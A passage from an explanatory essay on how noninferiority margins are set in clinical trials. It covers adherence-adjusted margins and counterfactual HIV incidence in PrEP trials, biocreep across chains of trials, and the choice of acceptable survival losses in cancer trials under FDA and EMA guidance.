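The second rule requires less of a new drug when the old one is working poorly. Hanscom and colleagues suggest combining it with a minimum, such as a 10% reduction relative to placebo, so that the requirement can't shrink to almost nothing. The third rule is stricter. It suits an injection tested against a pill, because people who forget pills still get the full benefit of an injection. If the new drug is also a pill, low adherence weakens it too, and even a good one would probably fail.

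An adaptive margin can correct large errors. In one of their examples, the planners assume that the active control prevents 50% of infections. If it prevents only 40%, the chance of passing a drug that is just bad enough that it should be rejected rises from 2.5% to 16%. If it prevents 60%, the chance of passing a good drug falls from 90% to 52%. Some earlier proposals only allowed researchers to tighten the margin, which would have addressed the first error but not the second.

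All of this depends on the fitted line, which the new trial can't test. At zero adherence, the formula predicts 91% more infections among men on the drug than on placebo, but a pill that nobody takes can't raise infections. The line is therefore least believable at low adherence, where the correction matters most. Several of the trials in women also had very low adherence, so an analysis that ignored adherence would wrongly suggest that the pill hardly works in women.

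People overstate how many pills they take, so a sponsor who measured adherence from their reports instead of blood tests would get a wider margin, which is easier to meet. Average adherence can also mislead, even when it is measured accurately. If 80% of participants take their pills but the other 20% run most of the risk, the pill prevents far fewer infections than the average suggests. This is a serious concern because 15 people in DISCOVER became infected while they had little or no drug in their blood.

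In its 2025 draft, the EMA strongly discourages changing a margin after the fact, because a company would struggle to prove that the results did not influence the change. Setting the margin with a formula fixed in advance largely avoids this problem, since the formula uses adherence rather than the number of infections. The EMA also acknowledges that the planned margin may no longer be appropriate if the active control performs differently than expected.

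### Estimating the infection rate without treatment

Another approach is to estimate how many participants would have caught HIV without any drug. Gilead did this in its trials of lenacapavir, an injection given every six months. *Estimation of the counterfactual HIV incidence in the PURPOSE trials* (Kelley, Matovu Kiweewa and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Before assigning anyone to a drug, the investigators tested everyone screened for the trial for HIV and used laboratory tests to tell recent infections from older ones. If the tests pick up infections from the past six months, for example, and there are 12 of these for every 1,000 uninfected people, the infection rate is about 24 per 1,000 per year, or 2.4 per 100.

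*FDA-Approved HIV-1 Capsid Inhibition With Lenacapavir* gives the results of PURPOSE 1, which enrolled 5,338 adolescent girls and young women in South Africa and Uganda. *Not Today* gives those of PURPOSE 2, in which 3,271 men and gender-diverse people who have sex with men took part in seven countries. The rates are infections per 100 person-years:

| | PURPOSE 1 | PURPOSE 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated rate without treatment | 2.41 | 2.37 |
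| Lenacapavir | 0 | 0.10 |
| TDF/FTC | 1.69 | 0.93 |
| TAF/FTC | 2.02 | not tested |
| Infections that TDF/FTC prevented, by these estimates | 30% | 61% |

The same pill was twice as effective in one trial as in the other, although the untreated infection rates were almost equal. PURPOSE 1 also resembles the invented example above. The infection rate on TAF/FTC was 1.20 times the rate on TDF/FTC. In a trial of just those two pills, with the same rates and about 170 infections, TAF/FTC would have met DISCOVER's noninferiority margin, even though its infection rate was only 16% below the estimated rate without treatment.

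Lenacapavir was also more effective than TDF/FTC in direct comparisons in both trials, so the case for it doesn't depend on the estimated untreated rate. The EMA's medicines committee recommended approving it in July 2025, according to *Global regulatory collaboration for the assessment of lenacapavir*. A drug about as effective as TDF/FTC would be a harder test of the method, because its apparent benefit could come entirely from an error in the estimated untreated rate.

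There is some evidence that the estimates were about right. Parienti (2025), in *Background HIV Incidence in PURPOSE 1 and 2 PrEP Trials*, found that participants who rarely took their pills caught HIV at or slightly above the estimated untreated rate. But participants were not randomly assigned to skip pills, and those who did may have had a higher or lower underlying risk than the others.

Researchers can also use adherence to estimate the untreated infection rate. *Evaluating adherence in an active-controlled HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis trial (PrEPVacc)*, from 2025, divides the infection rate on the pill by one minus the reduction that the measured drug levels imply. If the rate on the pill is 1 per 100 and the drug levels imply a 60% reduction, the untreated rate is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 per 100. The method still relies on the constancy assumption at each level of adherence.

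A third source is the placebo group of another trial. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Learning for Trials With External Controls*, estimated an untreated rate for HPTN 083 from AMP, a placebo-controlled trial of an antibody. After adjusting for age, race and gender, they estimated that 3.0% of participants would have been infected within a year without treatment. But the HPTN 083 participants may have lived where HIV spreads faster, and neither trial measured this. When Song and colleagues used region and rectal infections at enrolment as indirect signs of local risk, the estimate rose to between 4.3% and 5.5%, depending on the statistical method.

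The correction hardly changes the conclusion about cabotegravir, which prevents an estimated 86% of infections under the simple adjustment and 91% to 93% under the new methods. For TDF/FTC, the estimate rises from about 59% to between 72% and 78%. The new methods also assume that region affects a person's risk only through local HIV transmission, which can't be confirmed from the data. Tests detected TDF/FTC for 39% of person-years in AMP's placebo group, so that group wasn't really untreated.

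*Comparing Approaches for Estimating Counterfactual HIV Incidence Among Populations With High Vulnerability* (2026) compared three ways of estimating the untreated rate in Lima: following people over time, testing for recent infections and inferring the HIV rate from the gonorrhoea rate. The estimates agreed when researchers applied the methods to the same study, but differed when they borrowed data from another study, even after adjusting for differences between the participants. That favours the PURPOSE design, which takes its estimate from people screened for the same trial. Song and colleagues also warn that the link between gonorrhoea and HIV is weakening, because some people now take an antibiotic to prevent gonorrhoea and HIV treatment makes patients less likely to pass on the virus.

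Given an untreated rate, Glidden and colleagues would replace the usual ratio with a ratio of infections prevented:

(untreated rate − rate on the new drug) ÷ (untreated rate − rate on the active control)

They estimate that without either drug, DISCOVER's participants would have had 4.5 HIV infections per 100 person-years. At that rate, TAF/FTC prevented 1.03 times as many infections as TDF/FTC, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.11. One more infection on TAF/FTC would barely change this result, but it would have overturned the result of the conventional analysis.

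Part of that stability comes from a much looser standard. If the untreated rate is 4.5 and the TDF/FTC rate is 0.25, a new pill could have a rate of almost 2.4 and prevent half as many infections as TDF/FTC does. That rate is more than nine times the TDF/FTC rate, whereas DISCOVER's margin allowed 1.62 times. TAF/FTC did far better than either limit requires, but a weaker drug could meet the looser standard and fail DISCOVER's.

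There is a good argument for a looser standard when the active control is excellent. Dunn and colleagues imagine a trial in which one COVID-19 vaccine allows four times as many cases as another that prevents 95% of them. The worse vaccine would still prevent 80%, well above the 50% that the FDA and the World Health Organization wanted. Olivas-Martinez and colleagues calculate that an HIV prevention drug must prevent at least 73% of infections to keep half of cabotegravir's effect on the log scale. They propose requiring only 30% in active-controlled trials, as earlier placebo-controlled trials did, because a cheaper or more convenient drug could still prevent many infections.

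### How much old effects shrink

HIV pills may be an extreme case, since few drugs depend so heavily on behaviour. *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews* (Duro, Julious and Ren, 2022) looked for changes in treatment effects across medicine. It examined 236 reviews published in 2015 and 2016 by Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials. Each review covered at least four trials that its authors had classed as placebo-controlled, and the reviews included 2,489 trials in total, dating from 1931 to 2016.

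Duro and colleagues first checked whether later trials within a review found smaller effects. They did in 58.5% of the reviews, but the median correlation between effect size and publication year was weak, at −0.12. Patients on placebo tended to do better in later trials, while patients on the active treatment showed no clear trend.

They then removed the latest trial from each review and tried to predict its result from the earlier ones. The coefficient for the earlier effect was 0.88, which they interpret as a 12% smaller effect in the latest trial. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.76 to 1.01, so it narrowly includes 1, which would mean no shrinkage. An earlier thesis, Duro (2019), *Non-Inferiority Margin Setting from Indirect Comparison*, reports a coefficient of 0.92 with a similar interval.

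The 12% is only part of the drift in their model. The prediction also falls by 0.018 standard deviations for each year later the final trial is dated, which would add up to 0.18 over a decade. But each review supplies only one final trial, so this term compares different diseases and treatments and may not describe what happens to any one drug. The whole model explains half of the variation between results.

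The decline may also be due more to how research is done and published than to changes in the drugs' effects. Early trials are often small, and researchers are more likely to publish and follow up those with impressive results. Duro and colleagues cite a calculation in which this selection alone makes a first trial's effect 11% larger than the second's, almost exactly their own figure. They also had only published trials and used the publication year because they didn't know when each trial took place. The cause hardly matters for setting a margin, though, because M1 is too large whether the drug has weakened or the old trials overestimated its effect. Biocreep is worse if each new comparator starts from an inflated estimate.

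A 12% decline is smaller than the 19% allowance for streptokinase under the fixed-margin method, although that allowance also has to cover chance. The average is of little use for an individual drug, as the TDF/FTC results in the two PURPOSE trials show.

### Discounts with and without a reason

Statisticians reduce M1 to allow for such changes, which they call discounting. The simplest way is by a fixed rule, such as using the cautious end of the old confidence interval and perhaps subtracting a further fixed percentage. Glidden and colleagues call the first step an ad hoc penalty that doctors can't easily interpret. The rule also ignores anything researchers learn about adherence or risk during the trial. Its advantage is that a company can't negotiate a smaller discount.

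The FDA asks for a specific reason to reduce M1 further, such as a change in standard treatment, instead of an automatic discount. Reviewers can check a specific reason against evidence, but this approach gives less protection against changes that nobody anticipated.

In its draft, the EMA treats the share of the effect that a new drug must keep as a general safeguard. But it says the size of that share should depend on which violations of the constancy assumption are plausible, such as different patients, new standard treatments or more people stopping the drug. Companies should discuss these possible violations in the protocol.

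The effect of TDF/FTC can plausibly change a lot between trials, depending on who takes part. In PURPOSE 2, the estimated HIV infection rate without treatment was about 2.5 times the rate on TDF/FTC, so a margin of 1.62 would have ruled out a drug with no effect. In PURPOSE 1, it was only 1.43 times the rate on TDF/FTC, so a drug with no effect could have met the same margin. A company planning another trial against TDF/FTC among young women in South Africa and Uganda would need a margin well below 1.43, or a trial designed to show that its drug is better than TDF/FTC.

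## Biocreep, or how a series of successful trials could approve a useless drug

Biocreep can occur over a series of trials even when the margin is small enough for each one, because each slightly worse drug becomes the comparator in the next trial. D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003) warned in *Non-inferiority trials* that this could continue until the active controls were no better than placebo.

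### A chain of eight drugs

Suppose that 50% of patients recover on placebo and 70% on drug 1, an effect of 20 percentage points. Each later drug is truly 3 points worse than the one before, and passes a trial against it with a 5-point margin. The last column takes the original 20 points as exact and subtracts 5 for each trial since:

| Drug | Patients who recover | True effect over placebo | Effect that the trials have proved |
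|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20 points | 20 points |
| 2 | 67% | 17 points | more than 15 |
| 3 | 64% | 14 points | more than 10 |
| 4 | 61% | 11 points | more than 5 |
| 5 | 58% | 8 points | more than 0 |
| 6 | 55% | 5 points | none |
| 7 | 52% | 2 points | none |
| 8 | 49% | −1 point | none |

Drug 8 is worse than placebo, yet the conclusions of all seven noninferiority trials were correct, because each drug was less than 5 points worse than its comparator. By drug 6, the trials no longer rule out harm to patients, even though the drug still helps them.

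If regulators required companies to compare every new drug with drug 1, drug 2 could pass, but drug 3, which is 6 points worse than drug 1, would almost certainly fail. A drug with an effect below 15 points would rarely pass, however many drugs companies tested.

Requiring M1 to come from placebo-controlled trials of the comparator itself has the same result, since only drug 1 has such trials. A looser rule would let later drugs serve as comparators, with the last column of the table as their M1. If a new drug also had to keep half of M1, the margin would stay at 5 points until drug 4 became the comparator, and then fall to 2.5. Drug 5, which is 3 points worse than drug 4, should then fail, so the chain would end at drug 4, with just over half of the original benefit. Drug 8 would be approved only if trials kept using a margin that was justified for drug 1.

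### Losses, luck and weaker comparators

Even if each drug is only slightly worse than the last, such a chain rarely happens without luck. A drug as good as drug 1 has a 90% chance of passing a trial with about 1,770 patients per group. A drug 3 points worse than its comparator would pass a trial of that size less than a quarter of the time, and the chance of seven such drugs passing in a row is about 1 in 30,000. Companies would have to test about 30 of these drugs to get seven through, so biocreep is most plausible where many companies develop similar drugs.

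Trials that drugs pass by luck also understate how much worse each drug is than the last. Drug 2 is truly 3 points worse than drug 1, but to pass it has to look less than 2 points worse. Drugs like it that pass look only about 1 point worse on average. Adding up the results of all seven trials would give an estimate that drug 8 was about 14 points better than placebo.

A useless drug can also pass a single trial if the comparator has weakened, because the comparator's whole effect may now be smaller than the margin. Poor adherence also makes a worse drug more likely to pass. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of passing a drug that should fail can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

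Companies also choose the comparator, and an easy one to test against would be a weak drug whose past results make it look better than it is. D'Agostino and colleagues thought that always using the best available drug was a simple remedy. But we can only observe which drug has had the best results, and those may be partly due to luck.

### Eleven simulated trials in a row

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated this process. Each series began with a placebo-controlled trial of a drug that truly worked: patients on placebo had 1.5 times the event rate of patients on the drug. Ten noninferiority trials followed, each with 500 patients per group. To be approved, a new drug had to keep half of the comparator's effect on the log scale, as judged by the synthesis method. The approved drug with the highest estimated effect became the next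 comparator.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson drew the new drugs' true effects from a normal distribution on the log scale. They varied its average and spread, and ran 1,000 series for each combination. They called a drug ineffective if the event rate on placebo was at most 1.10 times the rate on the drug, and harmful if the event rate was lower on placebo than on the drug.

They also varied whether the constancy assumption held. In some series, the proportion of patients in whom the drugs worked changed at random from trial to trial, averaging 77%. In others, it fell steadily from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last, as might happen if patients who had found an effective drug stopped volunteering.

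The table gives the percentage of series that approved at least one ineffective drug, with the percentage that approved a harmful one in brackets. Each trial stopped after 100 events:

| Average effect of new drugs | Spread (log scale) | Constant effects | Effects vary at random | Effects decline steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0 (0) | 0.2 (0) | 0.2 (0) |
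| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.6 (0.3) | 3.1 (1.2) | 6.6 (4.3) |
| 1.36 | 0.05 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| 1.36 | 0.10 | 0.6 (0) | 1.4 (0) | 1.9 (0.2) |
| 1.36 | 0.50 | 0.5 (0.1) | 4.0 (1.7) | 7.1 (4.1) |
| 1.17 | 0.05 | 4.5 (0) | 8.9 (0.2) | 8.3 (0.2) |
| 1.17 | 0.10 | 6.0 (1.0) | 13.3 (3.1) | 16.3 (3.0) |
| 1.17 | 0.50 | 1.1 (0.3) | 4.5 (2.7) | 8.2 (4.9) |

With constant effects, biocreep was rare unless the new drugs were weak. A wide spread reduced biocreep in the bottom row, probably because very bad drugs are easy to reject and very good ones raise the standard. In the series with an average of 1.36 and a spread of 0.10, the comparator's effect fluctuated instead of declining, and its median after the last trial was still 1.5.

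Larger trials gave less protection when effects declined. In the worst row, raising the number of events per trial from 100 to 500 cut the rate of ineffective approvals from 6.0% to 1.0% when effects were constant, but only from 16.3% to 10.2% when they declined.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson then examined how ineffective drugs came to be approved in the declining series with an average of 1.36 and a spread of 0.10. These approvals came late, typically in the ninth trial, and in series that had approved many drugs. The first drug's true effect was no more than 1.5, but its estimated effect averaged about 1.93 in the series that later approved an ineffective drug and 1.74 in the others. Overestimating a drug's effect in the first placebo-controlled trial can therefore weaken every comparison that follows.

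The choice of comparator hardly mattered. When the simulated companies picked the approved drug that would give a useless new drug its best chance, ineffective approvals in the worst row stayed at 6.0%. A company trying to exploit the rules wants a comparator that is weak, overrated and precisely measured, but it can't tell an overrated drug from a good one. Drugs late in the chain are also measured imprecisely, since each link adds uncertainty, and the synthesis method accounts for all of it. When the simulation ignored that uncertainty, the 16.3% in the worst row rose to 30.7%.

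Everson-Stewart and Emerson concluded that biocreep is rare except when the constancy assumption fails. I think this is too reassuring, because they used a stricter margin than many real trials do. If the first drug's estimated effect matched its true effect, a new drug had to look about as good as the comparator to pass a trial with 500 events, and clearly better to pass one with 100. Fleming calculates that in an antibiotic trial with 300 patients and a margin of 15 percentage points, a drug could pass with an observed cure rate 5.9 percentage points below the comparator's.

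The other reason is that most of the simulations drew every new drug from the same fixed population, however weak the comparator had become, whereas each drug in the invented chain is a slightly worse version of the last. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also simulated something similar to the chain, with new drugs centred a little below the current comparator. For drugs with a spread of 0.05, an ineffective drug was approved in 23.3% of these series, compared with 0% when new drugs were centred on a fixed average of 1.36. Effects declined equally fast in both cases, so the decline can't explain the difference. But they ran this version only with declining effects, so their results don't show how much biocreep it would cause by itself.

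*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) is more pessimistic, concluding that the risk may be great even when constancy holds. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as failure. In the 2015 simulations, a drug is considered harmful if it keeps too little of the standard drug's effect, as with a pneumonia antibiotic that is meaningfully worse than the best one. If a drug must keep at least half the original effect, the invented chain fails at drug 5, three drugs before the benefit is gone.

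### Whether it has happened

If companies routinely used noninferiority trials to get worse drugs approved, the new drugs should do worse on average. *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* (Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues, 2010) pooled 175 comparisons from 170 published trials. The average ratio of bad outcomes on the new treatment to bad outcomes on the old was 0.994, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.978 to 1.010. Among the 130 comparisons that showed noninferiority, it was 0.995. The typical margin would have allowed a ratio of 1.31, far above either average.

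Journals may have turned down trials in which the new treatment did badly. Beryl and Vach (2011) reduced this problem in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* by starting from public registers, where companies list trials before the results are known. They found results for 63 of 74 completed trials. The new treatments did slightly better than the old ones on average, and Beryl and Vach judged biocreep "not imminent, at least on average".

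These averages are good evidence against a steady decline. If each successor is as likely to be 3 points better as 3 points worse, the chance of seven losses in a row is 1 in 128, even if no trial rejects a drug. But an average can't show whether the comparators worked, as Soonawala and colleagues acknowledge.

An average near 1 also leaves room for many individual losses. In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014), the question is how often a treatment that passes is truly worse than its comparator, by any amount. Gladstone and Vach took the margins and sizes of 174 real trials and simulated each one 10,000 times under three assumptions about the treatments entering it:

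| Treatments truly worse before the trial | Average share truly worse among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

They considered the middle row the most interesting and concluded that most margins protect too little. The favourable average in the registered trials fits the top row better. Even in that row, more than a third of the successful treatments are slightly worse than what they were tested against, although better ones offset them.

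There is less evidence about actual chains. Fleming describes one in antifungal drugs for patients with fever and very few white blood cells. The original drug, amphotericin B, reached the market in the 1970s on trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence of benefit. A newer form then succeeded in 49% of patients, the same as the original. Next, voriconazole succeeded in 23.7% of patients and the newer amphotericin in 30.1%, with a confidence interval that allowed for voriconazole being up to 12 percentage points worse. The FDA's advisers found this inadequate in October 2001, but voriconazole would have passed with a margin of 15 points and could then have become the next comparator.

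This was a near miss, and it may not be typical of antifungals. In *Secondary Analysis of a Systematic Review*, Komorowski, Bai and colleagues (2022) checked 32 antifungal noninferiority trials for results that increasingly favoured the active control and for successively weaker comparators. They found the risk of erosion uncommon, but warned that the trials were few and prone to bias.

Fleming considers the hazard clearest in ear infections, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. The FDA had approved more than a dozen antibiotics for each. This is biocreep only if the earliest antibiotics worked for these illnesses. If they never did, there was no effectiveness to lose from one drug to the next, and the mistake was using an ineffective drug as the first comparator.

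Medical devices may be more exposed to biocreep than drugs. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, found many comparisons of stents and valves from different manufacturers in which the new device had no clear advantage to justify a loss of efficacy. The margins often allowed more than 1.5 times as many bad outcomes. If two successive generations of a device each had 1.5 times as many bad outcomes as the one before, the rate would rise to 2.25 times the original.

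Concern in the US Congress led the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, to look for biocreep in the FDA's records. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010) covers 175 applications for new kinds of drugs submitted between fiscal years 2002 and 2009. The FDA had approved 18 of them based on noninferiority trials, with margins from 5% to 20%. GAO's auditors checked how the FDA had established that the comparators worked, especially where one generation of noninferiority trials followed another. They found no evidence of biocreep, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010). Psychiatric News' *FDA Reviews Use of Controversial Clinical Trials Design* adds that the auditors considered the new drugs more effective than placebo. However, the audit relied on the FDA's own reviews, and eight years may be too short to reveal a slow decline.

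### How regulators break the chain

The international guideline E9 describes a suitable comparator as one whose efficacy is "clearly established and quantified in well-designed and well documented superiority trials". Drug 2 in the hypothetical chain would not qualify, because it has only been shown to be noninferior to another drug. Fleming also concludes that approval alone doesn't make a drug a suitable comparator.

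The FDA guards against biocreep mainly by basing M1 on evidence against placebo and usually requiring new drugs to keep half of that effect. The link to placebo can still be indirect. For example, the FDA's margin for pneumonia relies on data from patients who took sulfapyridine in the 1930s, so it protects patients only if today's comparators work at least as well as that drug did.

The FDA has also tightened its practice. D'Agostino and colleagues attribute its move towards 10-point margins for antibiotics to concern about biocreep. A narrower margin requires more patients, who may be impossible to find for a rare infection. They thought regulating the comparator would address the same concern without requiring those extra patients. GAO found that by 2010 the FDA had limited the diseases for which it accepted noninferiority trials and was reviewing the trials' evidence more rigorously.

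Under the EMA's 2025 draft, a company that wants to prove an effect over placebo should choose patients like those in the comparator's placebo-controlled trials, justify any differences, and use a stricter margin if it expects the comparator's effect to have changed. If a trial's ability to detect differences is doubtful from the start, the draft advises against a noninferiority trial without a placebo group. If a placebo is not feasible, the company may have to show that its drug is better than the comparator. Drugs approved through a chain of such trials can't get gradually worse unless some of the results are wrong.

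## Cancer trials and the choice of an acceptable loss

Regulators guard against biocreep partly by insisting on a small M2, the acceptable loss. Researchers can estimate M1 from old trials, but choosing M2 takes clinical judgment. Cancer trials are a good place to examine that judgment because the loss is often measured in deaths.

### Margins in 285 trials

*A systematic review of noninferiority margins in oncology clinical trials* covers 285 trials published between 2000 and 2019. In 192 of them, researchers set the margin as a hazard ratio for outcomes such as death or relapse. These margins ranged from 1.05 to 2.05, with a median of 1.29. Another 31 trials compared the percentage of patients who responded to treatment, with margins from 5 to 20 percentage points and a median of 13.

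A hazard ratio of 1.29 means that patients on the new treatment die or relapse at a rate 29% higher. To see what that could cost, suppose that patients on the standard drug live for a median of 12 months and that their risk of dying stays constant. Dividing 12 by the hazard ratio gives the median survival on the new drug:

| Hazard ratio | Margin it represents | Median survival on the new drug | Extra deaths in the first year, per 100 patients |
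|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | Smallest in trials that measured survival | 11.4 months | 2 |
| 1.25 | Median in trials that measured survival | 9.6 months | 8 |
| 1.29 | Median in all 192 trials | 9.3 months | 9 |
| 1.82 | Largest in trials that measured survival | 6.6 months | 22 |

A trial with the median margin therefore has to rule out a loss of 2.7 months out of 12. A drug that truly caused a loss that large would rarely pass. To pass, a trial with 400 deaths would need an observed hazard ratio below about 1.06, which is a loss of about three weeks. But if a trial only just passes, the true loss could still be close to 2.7 months.

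The same hazard ratio adds far fewer bad outcomes when such outcomes are rare. If 5% of patients with early cancer relapse within five years, a hazard ratio of 1.29 raises that to 6.4%, which is one to two more relapses per 100 patients. This may help explain why margins were wider in early cancer (median 1.32) than in advanced cancer (1.25). A doctor therefore can't judge whether 1.29 is acceptable without knowing the disease.

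Some of these margins may be larger than the active control's whole effect. In the capecitabine case, the best estimate of leucovorin's effect was a hazard ratio of 1.264, so excluding 1.29 would not have shown that capecitabine had any effect beyond that of 5-FU alone. The FDA's margin, which preserved half of the cautious estimate of leucovorin's effect, was 1.044. If the drugs are equally good, a trial needs about 650 deaths for a 90% chance of excluding 1.29, and more than 22,000 for the same chance of excluding 1.044.

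Regulators' guidance does not appear to have narrowed the margins. The median margin was 1.25 in trials published up to 2006 and 1.31 in those published from 2017 on, although the earlier group has only 13 trials.

### The reasons researchers give

Many researchers don't explain their margins. Sidi, Stockton and Harel (2024), in *Non-inferiority Clinical Trials: Treating Margin as Missing Information*, cite five reviews that found a justification for the margin in 23%, 38%, 42%, 45% and 46% of published trials. The review of 285 cancer trials found a much higher share, 88%.

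The gap probably comes from what counts as a justification. In 39% of the cancer trials, researchers cited past survival rates, which show how long patients lived but not how much of that time was due to the drug or how much of it patients would give up. In another 32%, they cited the active control's effect in earlier trials, which is the evidence M1 requires. That figure is within the range of the other five reviews. In 9%, they said the margin was statistically appropriate or feasible. Expert opinion appears only in a category of other reasons, which also includes assumptions and margins copied from earlier trials and makes up 8% in total. Few researchers cited clinical judgment, which is supposed to determine M2.

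Reporting has improved across medicine. *Non-Inferiority Trials: A Systematic Review on Methodological Quality and Reporting Standards* compares trials published in 2014 and 2019. The share that gave a rationale for the margin rose from 37% to 57%, and the share that cited patients' values rose from 0.3% to 21%. The average absolute margin changed little, from 11 points to 10. Researchers may already have been choosing reasonable margins, or they may now be giving better explanations for the same numbers.

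Schumi and Wittes recommend that a doctor imagine 100 patients and decide how many fewer successes would be acceptable. They add that some investigators instead run the largest trial they can afford and justify the margin afterwards. A small budget makes a superiority trial less likely to succeed, but investigators running a noninferiority trial can make up for it by choosing a wide margin.

The HYPORT-Adjuvant trial compares one week of radiotherapy after breast cancer surgery with the standard three weeks. Its protocol, *Hypofractionated radiation therapy comparing a standard radiotherapy schedule (over 3 weeks)*, assumes that the cancer will return in or near the breast in 5% of patients on the standard schedule, and allows 3 percentage points more on the short one. The protocol is unusually frank about this choice, which it calls "arbitrary to a significant extent".

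They checked the 3-point margin against the benefit of radiotherapy. In older trials, radiotherapy reduced local recurrences within five years by 17 percentage points after breast-conserving surgery. After removal of the whole breast, the reduction was 14.7 points in patients whose cancer had reached the lymph nodes. Losing 3 of those 14.7 points would preserve about 80% of the effect, which is stricter than the FDA's usual standard of preserving half. The margin is also typical of breast cancer trials that test less surgery or radiotherapy. *Mapping the current landscape of locoregional therapy de-escalation trials* reports margins from 1.25% to 10% in such trials, with a median of 3.6%.

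With two fewer weeks of radiotherapy, recurrences could rise from 5 to 8 per 100 patients, an increase of 60%. Researchers can't use old radiotherapy trials to decide whether the shorter treatment is worth that risk. Those trials may also overstate how much radiotherapy helps today's patients. If only 10 in 100 would have a recurrence without it, radiotherapy prevents 5 recurrences per 100 patients, and 3 more recurrences would cancel more than half of that benefit.

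### Keeping half of the effect

The FDA rarely requires large heart trials to show that a drug keeps more than half of M1, "even if this might be clinically reasonable", because the trials would be too big. It also says the clinical judgment behind M2 may take into account how common the disease is and how many patients a trial could recruit. The FDA may ask a new drug to keep more than half of the active control's effect when that effect is large enough to make a strict margin practical.

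How much benefit the FDA protects therefore depends partly on how hard it is to test for its loss. This is understandable, because a margin that no trial could meet would keep out good drugs as well as bad ones. But patients have no reason to accept a larger loss just because few of them are available for a trial.

The EMA illustrates the calculation with an active control whose effect over placebo has a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 16. With a margin of 4, the share of the effect that the new drug keeps is at least:

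(10 − 4) ÷ 10 = 60%

If the true effect is 13, the middle of the interval, the drug keeps at least 9 ÷ 13, or 69%, of it. Either way, the drug beats placebo by at least 6 points, which leaves room for some error in the constancy assumption.

The EMA accepts such a fraction as a safeguard but not as a clinical justification, because it doesn't show what losing 4 points would mean for patients. If the outcome is death, a 4-point loss could mean one more death for every 25 patients. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* makes the same point with a margin of 2.5 points, which might be reasonable if the outcome is itching but would allow one extra death for every 40 patients if the outcome is death.

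The EMA wants companies to justify a margin clinically by looking at other trials in the same disease, both for differences that doctors considered important and for differences they dismissed as irrelevant. If there is little such evidence, companies should consult experts or patient representatives. The EMA expects a clinically irrelevant loss to be smaller than the minimal clinically important difference, the smallest change that matters to patients. The margin should also be considerably smaller than the effect of the weakest treatment that doctors still consider effective.

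This procedure can produce a margin too small for any company to test. The EMA wants the company to say so in that case, rather than substitute an achievable margin. For a drug like capecitabine, whose trial would have needed 22,000 deaths, the company might still be able to show that the drug works better than placebo or a weaker treatment. That is a smaller claim, but doctors would know what the trial had established. If a company labels an achievable margin "clinically acceptable", doctors can't tell whether anyone thought the loss acceptable or whether the company couldn't afford a larger trial.

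### The objection that M2 goes beyond the law

Industry statisticians wanted to abandon M2 and require only that a new drug beat placebo. EFSPI, their European federation, pointed out that companies consult different advisers, so they will choose different values of M2. It also asked how losing half of a drug's effect could count as "non-inferior" when researchers design superiority trials to detect smaller differences than that.

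EFSPI's best argument was that the requirements are inconsistent, because a drug with 30% of the standard drug's effect could succeed in a placebo-controlled trial but fail in a noninferiority trial. EFSPI argued that if regulators want to protect an existing benefit, the requirement should depend on whether an effective treatment exists, not on how the company designs its trial.

The 1995 policy that the FDA cited in defence of M2 clearly covers cancer. But the policy is stricter than M2, because it requires a new drug to be as effective as approved ones, and a drug that has lost 40% of the old drug's effect is less effective. The FDA states that its methods are meant to show that a new drug is effective, not that it is as effective as the active control.

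The FDA makes a stronger argument on ethical grounds, that a benefit too important to withhold during a trial is also worth protecting afterwards. This also answers much of the complaint about consistency, because few companies could avoid M2 by running a placebo-controlled trial when the old drug saves lives.

The complaint that M2 is subjective is still valid, and it also applies to the EMA's clinical justification. But EFSPI's remedy has a serious drawback. If M1 were enough, a new cancer drug could be approved even if it preserved almost none of the survival benefit of the drug it might replace.

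### Trading effect for other advantages

Many new cancer treatments are easier to take or less toxic than the old ones, and patients might accept a small loss of effect in return. The FDA may widen M2, the largest acceptable loss of effect, when a treatment has such advantages or when the main outcome is reversible. Under the EMA's draft, regulators would weigh advantages against a modest loss only after the trial.

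Take the EMA's example again, with a cautious effect of 10 points and an ordinary margin of 4. A company expects its drug to cause much less nausea and asks for a margin of 6. The trial then rules out any loss above 5 points:

| Nausea in the trial | With a margin of 6 agreed in advance | With a margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less on the new drug | Noninferior | Not noninferior, but better than placebo, and regulators can weigh the reduced nausea against the possible loss |
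| The same on both drugs | Noninferior, although the reason for the wider margin has disappeared | Not noninferior, with no advantage to make up for the possible loss |

The two approaches may lead to the same decision in the first row. In the second row, the wide margin gives the company credit for an advantage that doesn't exist. One passage in the FDA's guidance partly addresses this by allowing a wider margin if the drug "were shown" to have an advantage, but the guidance's later list of reasons for a wider margin doesn't repeat that condition for every kind of advantage.

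The EMA prefers that a company first show that its drug beats placebo, then test the drug's advantages as separate outcomes. This order is safer for side effects, which nobody can know before the trial, but it is harder to defend for convenience. Patients could say before the trial how much effect they would give up to take a tablet instead of an infusion. The EMA acknowledges that an easier form of administration can be well defined in advance, but makes no explicit exception for it. The company therefore cannot be sure that regulators will accept the loss of effect, even if the trial goes exactly as planned.

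### Asking doctors and patients

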